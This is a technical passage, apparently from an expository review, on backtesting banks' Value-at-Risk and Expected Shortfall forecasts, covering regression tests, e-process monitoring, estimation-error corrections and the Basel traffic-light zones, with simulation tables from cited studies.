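In effect, the intercept test pools the forecast errors Lₜ − eₜ, takes the worst 2.5% and checks whether they average zero. McNeil and Frey's test instead selects the days using the bank's VaR forecast, so it misses a bank that reports its 95% forecasts as 97.5% forecasts. The intercept test detects this because its cut-off comes from the data.

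Pooling the errors creates a small bias, however. Suppose half the days are calm and half are turbulent, with normal losses of standard deviation 1 and 2, and the bank reports the true 97.5% ES every day. The errors on each kind of day have an ES of zero but different VaRs, so the ES of the pooled errors is above zero, at 0.027. Perfect forecasts therefore look about 0.8% too low on average. This bias hardly matters with a few years of data, but with enough days the test would reject perfect forecasts.

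The regression tests can also fail to detect that a forecaster ignored useful information. A forecaster who reports the same ES every day, correct on average over calm and turbulent days, passes the intercept test as easily as a perfect forecaster of a portfolio whose risk never changes. The strict test cannot be calculated in this case because the regression cannot separate a constant forecast from the intercept. When forecasts vary, the intercept test checks only for errors in their overall level, and the strict test adds only a check on how strongly they move.

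### How the tests compare in simulations

Dimitriadis and Bayer compared their tests with those of McNeil and Frey and of Nolde and Ziegel. They simulated 10,000 return series for each of several models and sample sizes. The table shows how often two-sided tests at the 5% level rejected correct 97.5% forecasts in a model with fat-tailed shocks and parameters chosen to match the S&P 500. The figures for the regression tests use the adjusted variance.

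| Test | Forecasts needed | 250 days | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, strict | ES | 9% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Regression, auxiliary | VaR, ES | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Regression, intercept | ES | 14% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| McNeil–Frey, scaled | VaR, ES, volatility | 7% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| McNeil–Frey, unscaled | VaR, ES | 9% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Nolde–Ziegel, simple | VaR, ES | 29% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
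| Nolde–Ziegel, general | VaR, ES, volatility | 8% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

The simple version of Nolde and Ziegel's test rejects 29% of correct forecasts after one year, so its large-sample critical values are unusable for a record that short. The test includes the ES gap, which depends on a few large losses and so is far from normally distributed in a short record. The strict regression test rejects 24% of correct forecasts without the adjusted variance.

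To compare power fairly, Dimitriadis and Bayer first adjusted each test's critical value so that the test had the correct size. All three regression tests then rejected historical simulation forecasts more often than the other four tests did at nearly every significance level, and the strict and auxiliary versions did best.

They also introduced errors one at a time into a GARCH model and simulated 2,500 days. McNeil and Frey's tests rarely detected wrong volatility dynamics or a wrong level α, but they were good at detecting a wrong tail shape, which changes the distance between VaR and ES. In the one-sided comparison, they detected this error slightly better than the intercept test did. The comparison does not include the tests of Acerbi and Szekely or of Du and Escanciano, so it does not show that regression tests are the best choice overall.

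Dimitriadis and Bayer then applied the one-sided intercept test to forecasts for 200 large US stocks over 2,432 days. At the 5% level, the test rejected GARCH models with normal shocks for at least 94% of the stocks. When the models had t-distributed shocks, were estimated on at least four years of data and were updated at least quarterly, it rejected their forecasts for 7% to 14% of the stocks. The test would reject correct forecasts for about 5% of stocks, so the normal models probably failed mostly because their tails were too thin. Researchers still use these tests for new models, for example in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026).

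A decade of forecasts for 200 stocks is far more evidence than a supervisor has for one bank. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* reports how often the one-sided intercept test detects a constant ES forecast that is 10% too low. The simulated losses are independent and have the same distribution every day, and the test has a nominal level of 10%.

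| Losses | ES forecast | 250 days | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Normal | 10% too low | 20% | 58% | 85% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | Correct | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 10% too low | 2% | 9% | 21% |

The one-sided test rejects correct forecasts less often than its nominal level, while the two-sided test rejected them too often in the earlier table. In short records, the two-sided test presumably rejects mostly because the ES forecast appears too high. A year of data may not contain the rare losses that make up much of the true average.

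Fat tails make the error much harder to detect. Four years of data are usually enough when losses are normally distributed, but when losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the test misses the error in 79% of samples of that length, even under conditions simpler than any real portfolio's.

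## Monitoring ES day by day, and how many days it takes

The tests so far are designed for a finished record. A supervisor who suspects that a bank's ES is too low will not want to wait until the end of the year, but running an ordinary test every evening, as each day's loss arrives, produces too many false alarms.

### Why repeated testing goes wrong

The exact one-sided count test for a 99% VaR, run once at the 5% level after 250 days, rejects correct forecasts with a probability of 4.1%. If the supervisor instead runs it every evening on all the days so far and raises an alarm at the first rejection, one violation is enough during the first five days, two are enough up to day 35, and three up to day 82. Repeated testing adds further chances of rejecting correct forecasts, so a false alarm occurs in 15% of years and is eventually certain if the testing never stops.

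P-values are calibrated for one planned analysis, so they can become invalid when a supervisor checks the results repeatedly. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) replaces them with a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the supervisor looks.

### A bet against the forecasts

Let vₜ and eₜ be the bank's VaR and ES forecasts for day t. The daily statistic is

Xₜ = (Lₜ − vₜ)₊ / ((1 − α)(eₜ − vₜ))

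The numerator is the amount by which the loss exceeds VaR, and the denominator is the average excess implied by the bank's two forecasts. If the VaR forecast is right, the true average excess is (1 − α)(ES − vₜ), so

E[Xₜ] = (ES − vₜ)/(eₜ − vₜ)

This is one if the ES forecast is right, less than one if it is too high, and more than one if it is too low. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. It is like the payoff of a one-euro bet against the bank, where the bet makes money on average only if the bank understates ES.

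The supervisor starts with a capital of one and each evening stakes a fraction λₜ of it, before knowing the next day's loss. The capital then changes to

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 − λₜ + λₜXₜ)

This running product is the e-process, and the supervisor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold c.

If VaR is right and ES is never too low, no rule for choosing the stakes makes money on average, no matter when the supervisor stops. The capital starts at 1, so its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. If the chance were higher, a supervisor who stopped at 10 would hold more than 1 on average. In general, the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c, which is known as Ville's inequality.

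The argument doesn't require losses to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. Wang and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier ES backtests, all of which need assumptions about the losses or the form of the forecasts. Only one of the seven, by Hoga and Demetrescu, also works without a fixed sample size.

### Six days by hand

Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of 1.96 and an ES of 2.34 every day, and the supervisor always stakes 1% of the capital. The denominator of the daily statistic is 0.025 × 0.38 = 0.0095. On a day without a violation, the statistic is zero, so the supervisor loses the stake and the capital falls by 1%. A loss of 3 gives a statistic of 1.04/0.0095 = 109.5 and multiplies the capital by 0.99 + 1.095 = 2.085.

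| Day | Loss | Daily statistic | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 25.3 | 1.243 | 1.23 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.990 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 109.5 | 2.085 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.990 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 120.0 | 2.190 | 5.50 |

With a threshold of 5, the supervisor raises the alarm on day 6. Ten quiet days would then bring the capital back below 5, but the alarm stands because the guarantee applies to the first crossing.

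The same method works for VaR alone. The daily statistic in *Bet on Features* (2026) is the violation indicator divided by 1 − α. At the 99% level, it equals 100 on a day with a violation and zero otherwise. For the bank with seven violations in 250 days, a constant stake of 1% multiplies the starting capital by 1.99⁷ × 0.99²⁴³ = 10.7. If the VaR forecasts were correct, the probability of the capital ever getting that high would be at most 9.3%. The exact binomial probability was lower, at 1.4%, but it applies to a single test at the end of the year.

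This capital is also a likelihood ratio. A stake of 1% is a bet that the violation rate is 1.99% instead of 1%. The best stake in hindsight, 1.8%, would have given a capital of about 16, the same ratio as in Kupiec's test. The supervisor doesn't know that stake in advance, so ends up with less.

*Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) extends the approach to other risk measures and to comparisons with a regulator's standard model.

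### How much to stake

The choice of stake doesn't affect the guarantee, but it matters a lot for power. A supervisor who stakes everything goes bankrupt on the first day without a violation, and one who stakes almost nothing learns almost nothing. The usual aim is to make the logarithm of the capital grow as fast as possible. A simple approximation uses the statistics from past days:

λ = Σ(Xₛ − 1) / Σ(Xₛ − 1)², kept between 0 and 1/2

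Applied to the six days above, it gives a stake of 0.9% for day 7.

Wang and colleagues offer three versions. GREE uses the daily statistics as originally calculated. GREL recalculates them from past losses using today's VaR and ES forecasts, so it can raise the stake when today's forecasts look unusually low. GREM splits the starting capital equally between the two.

Oestmann and Dickhaus compared these rules in *On E-Backtesting*. In one simulation, the bank drew its 99% forecasts at random every evening, and its ES forecast was usually too high but sometimes too low. Within 1,000 days, the capital reached 3.5 in 7% of runs with GREE, 47% with GREL and 30% with GREM. In another simulation, volatility rose and fell slowly while the forecasts stayed constant. The capital reached 3.5 in 36% of runs with GREM and in 65% with a version of GREM that uses only the last 50 days. The shorter window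 helps because it raises the stake during a turbulent period and lowers it again afterwards. That version seems the better choice for a bank whose violations cluster, like the one in the running example.

### When the VaR forecast is wrong

The guarantee assumes a correct VaR. October 2026 brought a paper by Ruodu Wang and Jingcheng Yu, *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, which shows what happens without it. If the ES forecast is right but the VaR forecast may be wrong, the mean of the daily statistic is

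E[Xₜ] = 1 + (m(vₜ) − eₜ)/(eₜ − vₜ)

Here m(v) is again the expected value of v + (L − v)₊/(1 − α), which is never below the true ES. So, as with the ES gap, an error in VaR can push the mean above one and make a correct ES forecast look too low, but it cannot hide an ES forecast that is too low.

For standard normal losses at the 97.5% level and a correct ES, a VaR that is 10% too low raises the mean to 1.09. If the VaR is 10% too high, the mean rises to 1.22, because the gap between ES and VaR in the denominator shrinks. A bank can draw suspicion by reporting a cautious VaR with a correct ES. This effect is weak compared with that of understating ES. If the VaR is correct and the ES is 10% too low, the mean is 2.6, so the capital grows much faster.

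### Monitoring without a VaR forecast

A statistic that used only the loss and the ES forecast would be simpler, but Wang and colleagues proved that none works for all loss distributions with a finite mean. Such a statistic would need a mean of at most one whenever the ES forecast is high enough, and above one whenever it is too low. The earlier coin toss between two portfolios shows that this is impossible. If the mean is at most one for each portfolio, it is also at most one for the mixture, even though the mixture's ES is higher.

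A weaker statistic uses only whether the loss exceeds the ES forecast. ES is at least as large as VaR, so losses exceed a correct ES forecast with a probability of at most 1 − α. A bet that pays 1/(1 − α) times the stake on such losses therefore can't make money on average if the forecast is correct, but it often can't when the forecast is too low either. If losses are normal and the 97.5% ES forecast is 10% too low, losses exceed it on 1.8% of days. The bet needs 2.5% to break even, so it loses money on average.

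Wang and Yu instead calculate the running product for each candidate for the true VaR and use the smallest. If the true VaR is among the candidates, the smallest product cannot exceed the product for the true VaR, so the guarantee still holds. The candidates need some structure across days, because if VaR could take any value on each day separately, the method would reduce to the weak bet just described.

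They get this structure from an AR-GARCH model, in which a day's expected loss depends on the previous loss and its volatility follows a GARCH equation. VaR is then the expected loss plus volatility times a constant. The method searches over the model's coefficients, the initial variance and that constant, but keeps them the same for all days. It needs two assumptions:

- Some fixed choice of these values gives the true VaR on every monitored day. The shocks need not be independent, and the tail beyond VaR may change shape.
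- The reported ES is above the true VaR by at least a small margin, set at 0.01 on the scale of the standardised losses.

A computer can only search a grid of values, so it may miss the true minimum and report a capital that is too high. When Wang and Yu halved the grid spacing for selected simulated records, the alarm disappeared in at most 1% of all records in any setting.

The next table shows how often the capital reached 10 when the 97.5% ES forecast was 10% too low. Losses were independent with a constant distribution. The comparison method is GREE, which received the true VaR.

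| Losses | Method | 250 days | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ES only | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| Normal | GREE with true VaR | 10% | 32% | 67% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | ES only | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | GREE with true VaR | 2% | 3% | 6% |

With correct ES forecasts, both methods raised an alarm in at most 2% of samples, well below the guaranteed limit of 10%.

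The two methods also set their stakes differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of not knowing the true VaR. When Wang and Yu kept the stakes the same and supplied the true VaR, detection after 1,000 days rose from 60% to 84% for normal losses and from 9% to 14% for fat-tailed ones. The one-sided intercept test, which is run only once, detected the same error in 85% of samples with normal losses and 21% with fat-tailed ones, at a nominal level of 10%, so a supervisor who wants to be free to act on any day loses a good deal of power.

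A cautious period makes later errors harder to detect, because the rules base their stakes on past data and the stakes are then too small. In another simulation, the bank's ES was 10% too high for 300 days and then 10% too low for 500. With normal shocks, the ES-only capital reached 5 during the second period in 36% of samples, compared with 42% when the bank understated ES from the start. For GREE, the figures were 29% and 46%.

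Wang and Yu also applied the methods to 97.5% forecasts for the NASDAQ index from January 2005 to the end of 2021. The table gives the trading day on which the capital first reached 10.

| Forecast | ES only | GREE | GREL | GREM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-GARCH, normal shocks | 363 | 714 | 480 | 541 |
| AR-GARCH, Student's t | 363 | 942 | 541 | 541 |
| AR-GARCH, skewed t | 541 | 3,478 | 1,345 | 2,590 |
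| Skewed t, ES raised by 10% | never | never | never | never |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 764 | 925 | never | 934 |

The ES-only method raised the first alarm in every row that had one. Day 363 fell in June 2006 and day 541 in late February 2007, before the financial crisis. Being first does not prove that the method is better, because nobody knows the true ES of the NASDAQ on those days, and an early alarm could also mean that the AR-GARCH assumption fails. The agreement between methods is more convincing. All four eventually raised an alarm for the skewed t model, which is often considered good for stock returns, and none did after a 10% increase in its ES.

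### Which thresholds carry a guarantee

A threshold of 20 guarantees a false alarm probability of at most 5%, and a threshold of 10 guarantees at most 10%. These limits hold for every loss distribution, including unrealistic ones, so actual false alarm rates are usually much lower. Glenn Shafer therefore suggested in 2021 a lower threshold of 1/√a − 1 for an approximate false alarm probability of a, which is about 3.5 for a = 5%.

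Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated correct 99% forecasts for normal losses over 1,000 days with GREM:

| Threshold | Guaranteed limit | Shafer's approximate level | Simulated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 45% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 3.5 | 29% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 11% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.23% | 0.16% |

False alarms were even rarer with fat-tailed losses. They recommend Shafer's thresholds in practice, but these simulations cover only independent losses, constant forecasts and four years of monitoring. The longer monitoring lasts, the more chances the capital has to reach a low threshold. In Wang and Yu's simulations with normal losses and correct forecasts, the capital under GREE reached 2 in 8% of samples within 250 days and in 13% within 1,000. A supervisor who uses a threshold of 3.5 for a decade cannot assume that the false alarm rate will stay below 5%.

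Ruodu Wang proposes several alarm zones, with the lower ones prompting closer monitoring or an investigation. This suits a supervisor better than a single threshold, as long as nobody treats a capital of 3.5 as significant at the 5% level.

### How many days it takes

Oestmann and Dickhaus also simulated how long a supervisor must wait for an alarm. The table shows the days needed for a 70% chance of detection with GREM when losses are normally distributed. In the rows marked "half the gap", VaR is right, but the reported distance between VaR and ES is half the true one.

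| Level | Error | ES too low by | Violation rate | Days, threshold 3.5 | Days, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Half the gap | 6% | 1% | 2,880 | 5,347 |
| 99% | VaR and ES 10% too low | 10% | 1.8% | 1,323 | 2,465 |
| 99% | VaR and ES 20% too low | 20% | 3.1% | 310 | 567 |
| 99% | VaR and ES 50% too low | 50% | 12% | 38 | 71 |
| 95% | Half the gap | 10% | 5% | 550 | 1,002 |
| 95% | VaR and ES 10% too low | 10% | 6.9% | 762 | 1,348 |
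| 95% | VaR and ES 20% too low | 20% | 9.4% | 156 | 302 |

At the 99% level, detecting half the gap takes more than 11 years with the approximate threshold and 21 years with the guaranteed one. At 95%, it takes about two and four years, respectively. Detection is faster at 95% because the supervisor learns about the size of tail losses only on days with a violation, and violations occur five times as often at that level. On average, 2,880 days at 99% contain 29 violations and 550 days at 95% contain 28, so the two periods provide practically the same amount of evidence.

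The frequency of violations also explains most of the difference between the first two rows. The daily statistic has a mean of about 2 in both, but when VaR is also too low, violations occur on 1.8% of days instead of 1%, so the supervisor collects the roughly 24 it needs in less than half the time. When both forecasts are half their true values, violations occur on one day in eight and each counts for more, so five are typically enough.

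An ES error can be easier to detect when VaR is right than when VaR is also wrong. At threshold 3.5, detection takes 868 days when ES is 10% too low and VaR is right, and 1,323 days when both are 10% too low. Understating the gap between VaR and ES by half is a smaller error, which puts ES only 6% too low at the 99% level. Oestmann and Dickhaus conclude that the size of the ES error matters more than whether VaR is also wrong.

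Detection can also be slower at the lower level. If a bank assumes normal losses with the right variance, but losses follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, detection at threshold 3.5 takes 991 days at 99% and 2,370 days at 95%. The normal model understates ES by 23% at 99% but by only 8% at 95%, and the larger error at 99% outweighs the smaller number of violations.

Detection generally takes longer when tails are fat. With five degrees of freedom and a 99% VaR and ES that are both 10% too low, it takes 5,495 days instead of 1,323. A bank that reports constant forecasts can also go undetected for a long time. When volatility followed a GARCH process with t-distributed shocks, detecting constant 99% forecasts took 5,499 days at threshold 3.5.

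### The best case and the worst case

Oestmann and Dickhaus also derived a lower bound that does not assume normally distributed losses. The supervisor's easiest case is a portfolio whose losses beyond VaR are all the same size, because a single violation then shows the full excess. If the bank reports half the gap between VaR and ES at the 99% level, the best stake is about 0.5%. Each violation doubles the capital, and each other day reduces it by 0.5%. A typical stretch of 100 days, with one violation, multiplies the capital by 2 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 1.21. At that rate, the capital takes roughly 640 days to reach 3.5 and 1,540 to reach 20. In their simulations, a 70% chance of detection takes 820 days for the threshold of 3.5 and 1,877 for 20.

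Normally distributed losses take about three times as long, partly because excesses vary in size and because the supervisor has to learn the right stake. In the best case, the number of days needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α) and to the inverse square of the error in the gap, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number of days.

There is no corresponding upper bound. Suppose a portfolio never loses more than its reported VaR except on one day in a million, when the loss is enormous. Its true ES can be many times the reported one, yet ten years of data will almost certainly contain no violation. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that for any number of days, any stakes and any degree of understatement, some loss distribution makes the chance of detection arbitrarily small. A supervisor therefore has to assume something about the tail to say how long it takes to detect a given error.

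## How estimation error distorts the tests

The tests so far treat VaR and ES forecasts as given numbers. In practice a bank fits a model to a limited number of past days, so its forecasts contain errors even if it has chosen the right model. These errors change how often a test rejects.

Suppose the bank with seven violations in 250 days had the same loss distribution every day. If its VaR was the true 99% quantile, the probability of seven or more violations was 1.4%. If the bank instead used the third-largest loss of the previous 250 days as its VaR all year, it would have seven or more violations whenever at most two of the nine largest losses in the two years fell in the first year. Each of those losses is equally likely to fall in either year, so this is like getting at most two heads in nine coin tosses, which has a probability of 9%. Seven or more violations are therefore about six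 times as likely as the binomial distribution implies.

### Two different null hypotheses

The question being asked determines which of the two probabilities matters. One null hypothesis is that every reported VaR was the true conditional quantile. Under this hypothesis, violations are independent and each has a probability of 1%, so the usual tests apply regardless of how the bank produced its forecasts. The e-processes for daily monitoring also test this hypothesis.

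The other null hypothesis is that the model family is right, meaning that some parameter values would give the true VaR every day. The bank still had to estimate those values. Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Estimation risk effects on backtesting for parametric value-at-risk models*, show that the usual critical values are wrong for testing this hypothesis.

A supervisor who sets capital from VaR should care mainly about the issued forecasts, because a VaR that is too low leaves the bank equally short of capital whether the cause is an unlucky sample or a bad model. But a model developer who discards every model whose issued forecasts fail a test will lose good ones that only needed more data.

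Estimated forecasts almost never satisfy the first hypothesis exactly. *Backtesting and estimation error* (Tsafack and Cataldo, 2021) shows that even an unbiased VaR estimator is likely to produce too many violations, and proposes an adjustment. For example, suppose losses are standard normal and a bank's 99% VaR forecasts average the correct 2.33, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10% of VaR. Violations then occur on 1.17% of days, because a forecast that is too low adds more violations than one that is too high by the same amount removes.

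### Why holding out the test data is not enough

The usual precaution is to fit the model on one period and test it on a later one, so that it doesn't look good merely because the bank fitted it to the test data. Estimation error remains and may affect every forecast in the test period in the same way.

Suppose losses are normal with mean zero. A bank estimates their standard deviation from 500 days of data and uses that estimate to forecast 97.5% VaR for the next 2,500 days. The estimate is typically off by about 3%, which moves the violation probability by about 0.36 percentage points, or nine violations over the test period. Chance alone gives the violation count a standard deviation of 7.8, and estimation error raises it to 12. A test that allows only for chance therefore rejects this correct model 20% of the time instead of 5%. A longer test period makes the problem worse. The same estimation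 error affects every day, so its effect on the count grows in proportion to the number of days, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number.

Escanciano and Olmo (2010), in *Backtesting parametric value-at-risk with estimation risk*, derive the correct variance for large samples. With R days for estimation, P days for testing and a target violation probability p, the excess number of violations divided by √P has variance

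p(1 − p) + 2λ₁Aρ + λ₂AVA′

The first term is the variance from chance. A measures how strongly the violation probability responds to each parameter, and V is R times the variance of the parameter estimates. ρ is the covariance between a day's violation and that day's effect on the estimates. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on P/R and on how the bank updates its model. If the bank never updates it, λ₁ is zero and λ₂ is P/R. The corrected test divides by the square root of the full expression instead of √(p(1 − p)).

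Updating the model can reverse the distortion. In the volatility example, a large loss causes a violation but also raises later volatility estimates, which makes further violations less likely. The formula gives these rejection rates for the correct model with a nominal 5% test:

| Days used to estimate volatility | 500 test days | 2,500 test days |
|---|---|---|
| First 500, never updated | 8% | 20% |
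| All past days, updated daily | 5% | 5% |
| Latest 500, updated daily | 4% | 2.5% |

Estimation error adds two terms to the variance of the test statistic, which the usual test ignores. These terms cancel when the bank estimates its model on all past days, but when it uses only the latest 500, they reduce the variance, so the usual test rejects too rarely.

The dynamic quantile test needs no correction for estimation error under Engle and Manganelli's theory, but Escanciano and Olmo point out that this theory applies only when the test period is negligibly short relative to the estimation period.

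### How large the distortions are

Escanciano and Olmo applied their formula to simulated GARCH returns with nearly normal shocks and parameters that the bank estimates once. With 250 days for estimation and 500 for testing, the usual count test at the 95% VaR level would reject a correct model about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Their corrected test came much closer to 5% in simulations. But at the 99% level, violations are so rare that the normal approximation was poor with or without the variance correction.

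They also fitted a GARCH model with normal shocks to 250 days of S&P 500 returns, tested it on the next 250, and repeated this for five periods between 2000 and 2006. In the third period, the 95% VaR had four violations, against an expected 12.5. The usual statistic was −2.47, which rejects the model at the 5% level, and the corrected one was −1.73, which does not. The correction weakens this evidence against GARCH, but it does not make the VaR forecasts more accurate.

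In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2023) extend the correction to Nolde and Ziegel's joint tests of VaR and ES. They simulated 1,000 samples from a GARCH model whose expected return also depends on the previous day's return, and estimated the parameters once per sample. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected the correct model before and after the correction, for 97.5% forecasts and t-distributed shocks with five degrees of freedom. The column headings give the number of days used for estimation and for testing.

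| Test | 500 / 500 | 2,500 / 500 | 500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 11% → 5% | 8% → 6% | 24% → 6% | 9% → 5% |
| Cumulative violations (Du and Escanciano) | 12% → 7% | 9% → 7% | 29% → 8% | 10% → 6% |
| Violations and ES gap | 21% → 13% | 19% → 15% | 31% → 13% | 14% → 9% |
| The same, multiplied by volatility | 43% → 23% | 45% → 36% | 42% → 18% | 28% → 19% |

The correction helps most when the estimation period is short and the test period is long, as the theory predicts. It helps least with 2,500 days for estimation and 500 for testing, where the parameters are fairly accurate and the joint tests reject too often mainly because a few large losses dominate the ES gap. Using volatility as a test function gives poor results even after the correction.

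The corrected tests also reject wrong models less often, by up to 10 to 15 percentage points when both periods have 2,500 days. Part of this loss is only apparent, because a test that rejects too many correct models also rejects more wrong ones.

Barendse and colleagues then tested forecasts for the FTSE 100 index from a GARCH model fitted to the latest 500 days. Over two years from mid-2007, losses exceeded the model's 97.5% VaR on 24 of 507 days, when about 13 violations were expected. Correcting for estimation error raised the p-value of the count test from 0.02 to 0.12. But if the issued VaRs had been right, the probability of 24 or more violations would have been only about 0.3%. (The uncorrected p-value is higher because their test estimates the variance from the record.) A supervisor should therefore not be reassured by the 0.12 about the VaRs the bank used during the crisis.

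The increase is also puzzling because the variance formula implies a smaller variance, and so a lower p-value, for a correct model fitted by maximum likelihood to a moving window, as in the volatility example. The model may be wrong, or the estimates of the extra terms may be too noisy, so the simulations are better evidence for the correction than the FTSE results.

### An ES outcome that ignores small VaR errors

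These corrections work for models with few parameters. In *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, published in November 2026, Du, Escanciano and Pei consider models that may have more predictors than days of data. Such models often use the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero and drops many predictors. The shrinkage biases the forecasts, and the bias can be larger than the random variation that the test allows for. Increasing the variance used in the test does not remove this bias, so Du, Escanciano and Pei change the test statistic instead.

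They start by replacing each day's loss with an adjusted outcome:

Rₜ = vₜ + (Lₜ − vₜ)₊/(1 − α)

This is the noisy measurement of ES from the joint score. Its mean equals ES at the true VaR, and small errors in VaR hardly change that mean.

A simpler outcome than R, equal to L/(1 − α) on violation days and zero otherwise, also has ES as its mean if the VaR forecast is right. But for standard normal losses at the 97.5% level, a VaR forecast that is 3% too low raises the mean of the simpler outcome by 12%, while it raises the mean of R by only 0.2%. Acerbi and Szekely's Z₂ uses the simpler outcome, divided by the ES forecast.

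### Removing what the ES model could absorb

The difference Rₜ − eₜ still contains the full error in the ES forecast. Suppose the model forecasts ES as a constant plus a multiple of recent volatility, and the tester wants to know whether credit spreads contain further information. The obvious test is to multiply Rₜ − eₜ by the credit spread and check whether the average product is zero. But spreads tend to be high when volatility is high. If the estimated coefficient on volatility is slightly too low, the average product will be positive even though spreads add no information.

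Du, Escanciano and Pei therefore regress the test variable w on all the predictors X in the ES model, using only the estimation data, and keep the part that the predictors cannot explain. For a linear ES model, the daily term in the test is

(Rₜ − eₜ)(wₜ − Xₜ′c)

where c contains the coefficients of that regression. The remainder is uncorrelated with every predictor in the model, so a small error in any ES coefficient no longer shifts the average. Econometricians call such a test orthogonal. The final statistic compares the average with its standard error, allowing for correlation between days.

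This protection also means that the test cannot check whether ES is right on average, because the ES model contains a constant and a constant test variable therefore leaves no remainder. If the true ES is a linear function of the predictors and a bank reports 90% of it every day, the expected value of the statistic's average is still zero. The orthogonal test can show that the model lacks a predictor or has the wrong form, but a supervisor needs another test to detect a uniform understatement of ES.

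### Simulations and an application to economic growth

Du, Escanciano and Pei simulated correctly specified models with fat-tailed shocks and predictors, and estimated ES with the lasso. They estimated on the first 70% of each sample and tested on the rest, with VaR and ES at the 90% level. The table shows rejection rates for a nominal 5% test before and after they removed the explained part of the test variable. Both versions of the test use the adjusted outcome.

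| Predictors | 250 observations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.5% → 5.5% | 13.0% → 6.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| 50 | 12.0% → 6.5% | 19.0% → 3.5% | 20.0% → 6.5% |
| 100 | 19.5% → 3.0% | 22.0% → 8.5% | 28.5% → 6.0% |
| 150 | 39.5% → 7.5% | 30.5% → 6.5% | 33.5% → 4.5% |

More data did not fix the uncorrected test, because the test period grew along with the estimation period. Each figure comes from only 200 samples, so differences of a few percentage points between the corrected rates could easily be due to chance.

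The correction did less well in other settings. When ES was estimated by ordinary least squares with 150 predictors and 250 observations, the corrected test still rejected 19.5% of correct models. In a separate experiment, the test variable was an omitted predictor that had no effect on the outcome, and the corrected test rejected the model in 6% to 17% of samples. When the model omitted a relevant predictor, the test had much more power with that predictor as the test variable than with the squared ES forecast.

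Their application forecasts quarterly GDP growth in the G7 economies, not daily trading losses. The forecasts cover the worst 10% of growth outcomes, use up to 64 predictors and run from 2002 or 2003 to 2019. For the United States, the orthogonal test rejected an ES model based only on past growth (p = 0.0009), which suggests that financial indicators contain additional information about downturns, although the lasso had selected none of those indicators.

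For Canada, the correction raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.81 when the test used two nonlinear financial variables, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.006 when the test variable was the squared ES forecast. Nobody knows the true model, so the data can't be used to tell which results are right. Only six of Canada's 68 growth outcomes fell below the forecast quantile, which is very little evidence for any test of the tail.

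The adjusted outcome and the regression step work the same way for daily losses, but the rejection rates may differ because a year of 97.5% forecasts has about six violations, and the simulations used a level that produces four times as many. The test also requires the bank's predictors and estimation data, while a violation count requires only the reported VaRs and the losses, so the test is better suited to a bank's own model reviewers than to an outside supervisor who sees only the forecasts.

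## What bank regulators test, and what banks' records show

Bank supervisors use a much simpler check than most of the tests described so far. Under the current international standard, the capital a bank holds against trading losses depends on its 97.5% ES, but the backtest counts only violations of a one-day VaR. The standard doesn't require anyone to test the ES forecast.

The ES used to set capital covers horizons of ten days or more and reflects a period of market stress, while the VaR in the backtest covers the next trading day. A good backtest result is therefore indirect evidence about the accuracy of that ES.

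### Three zones for the whole bank

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a standard in force since January 2023, requires each bank to count violations of its 99% VaR over the past 250 trading days. The count puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone and determines a multiplier for its modelled capital requirement. The table combines the zones with the probabilities from the Basel Committee's guidance. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within VaR, so an accurate model has 99% coverage.

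| Violations | Zone | Multiplier | Probability at 99% coverage | At 98% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

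An accurate model has five or more violations, and so leaves the green zone, in 10.8% of years. A model with twice the right violation rate stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. The red zone is reserved for models that are almost certainly inaccurate, and even a model with 95% coverage, which has five times the right violation rate, avoids it in 19.5% of years.

The bank in the running example has seven violations, which puts it in the middle of the amber zone. Its multiplier rises 22%, from 1.50 to 1.83. Seven violations are about fifteen times as likely at 97% coverage as at 99%, so the higher charge seems reasonable. But the charge does not account for the clustering of these violations, and it does not make the bank's model react faster.

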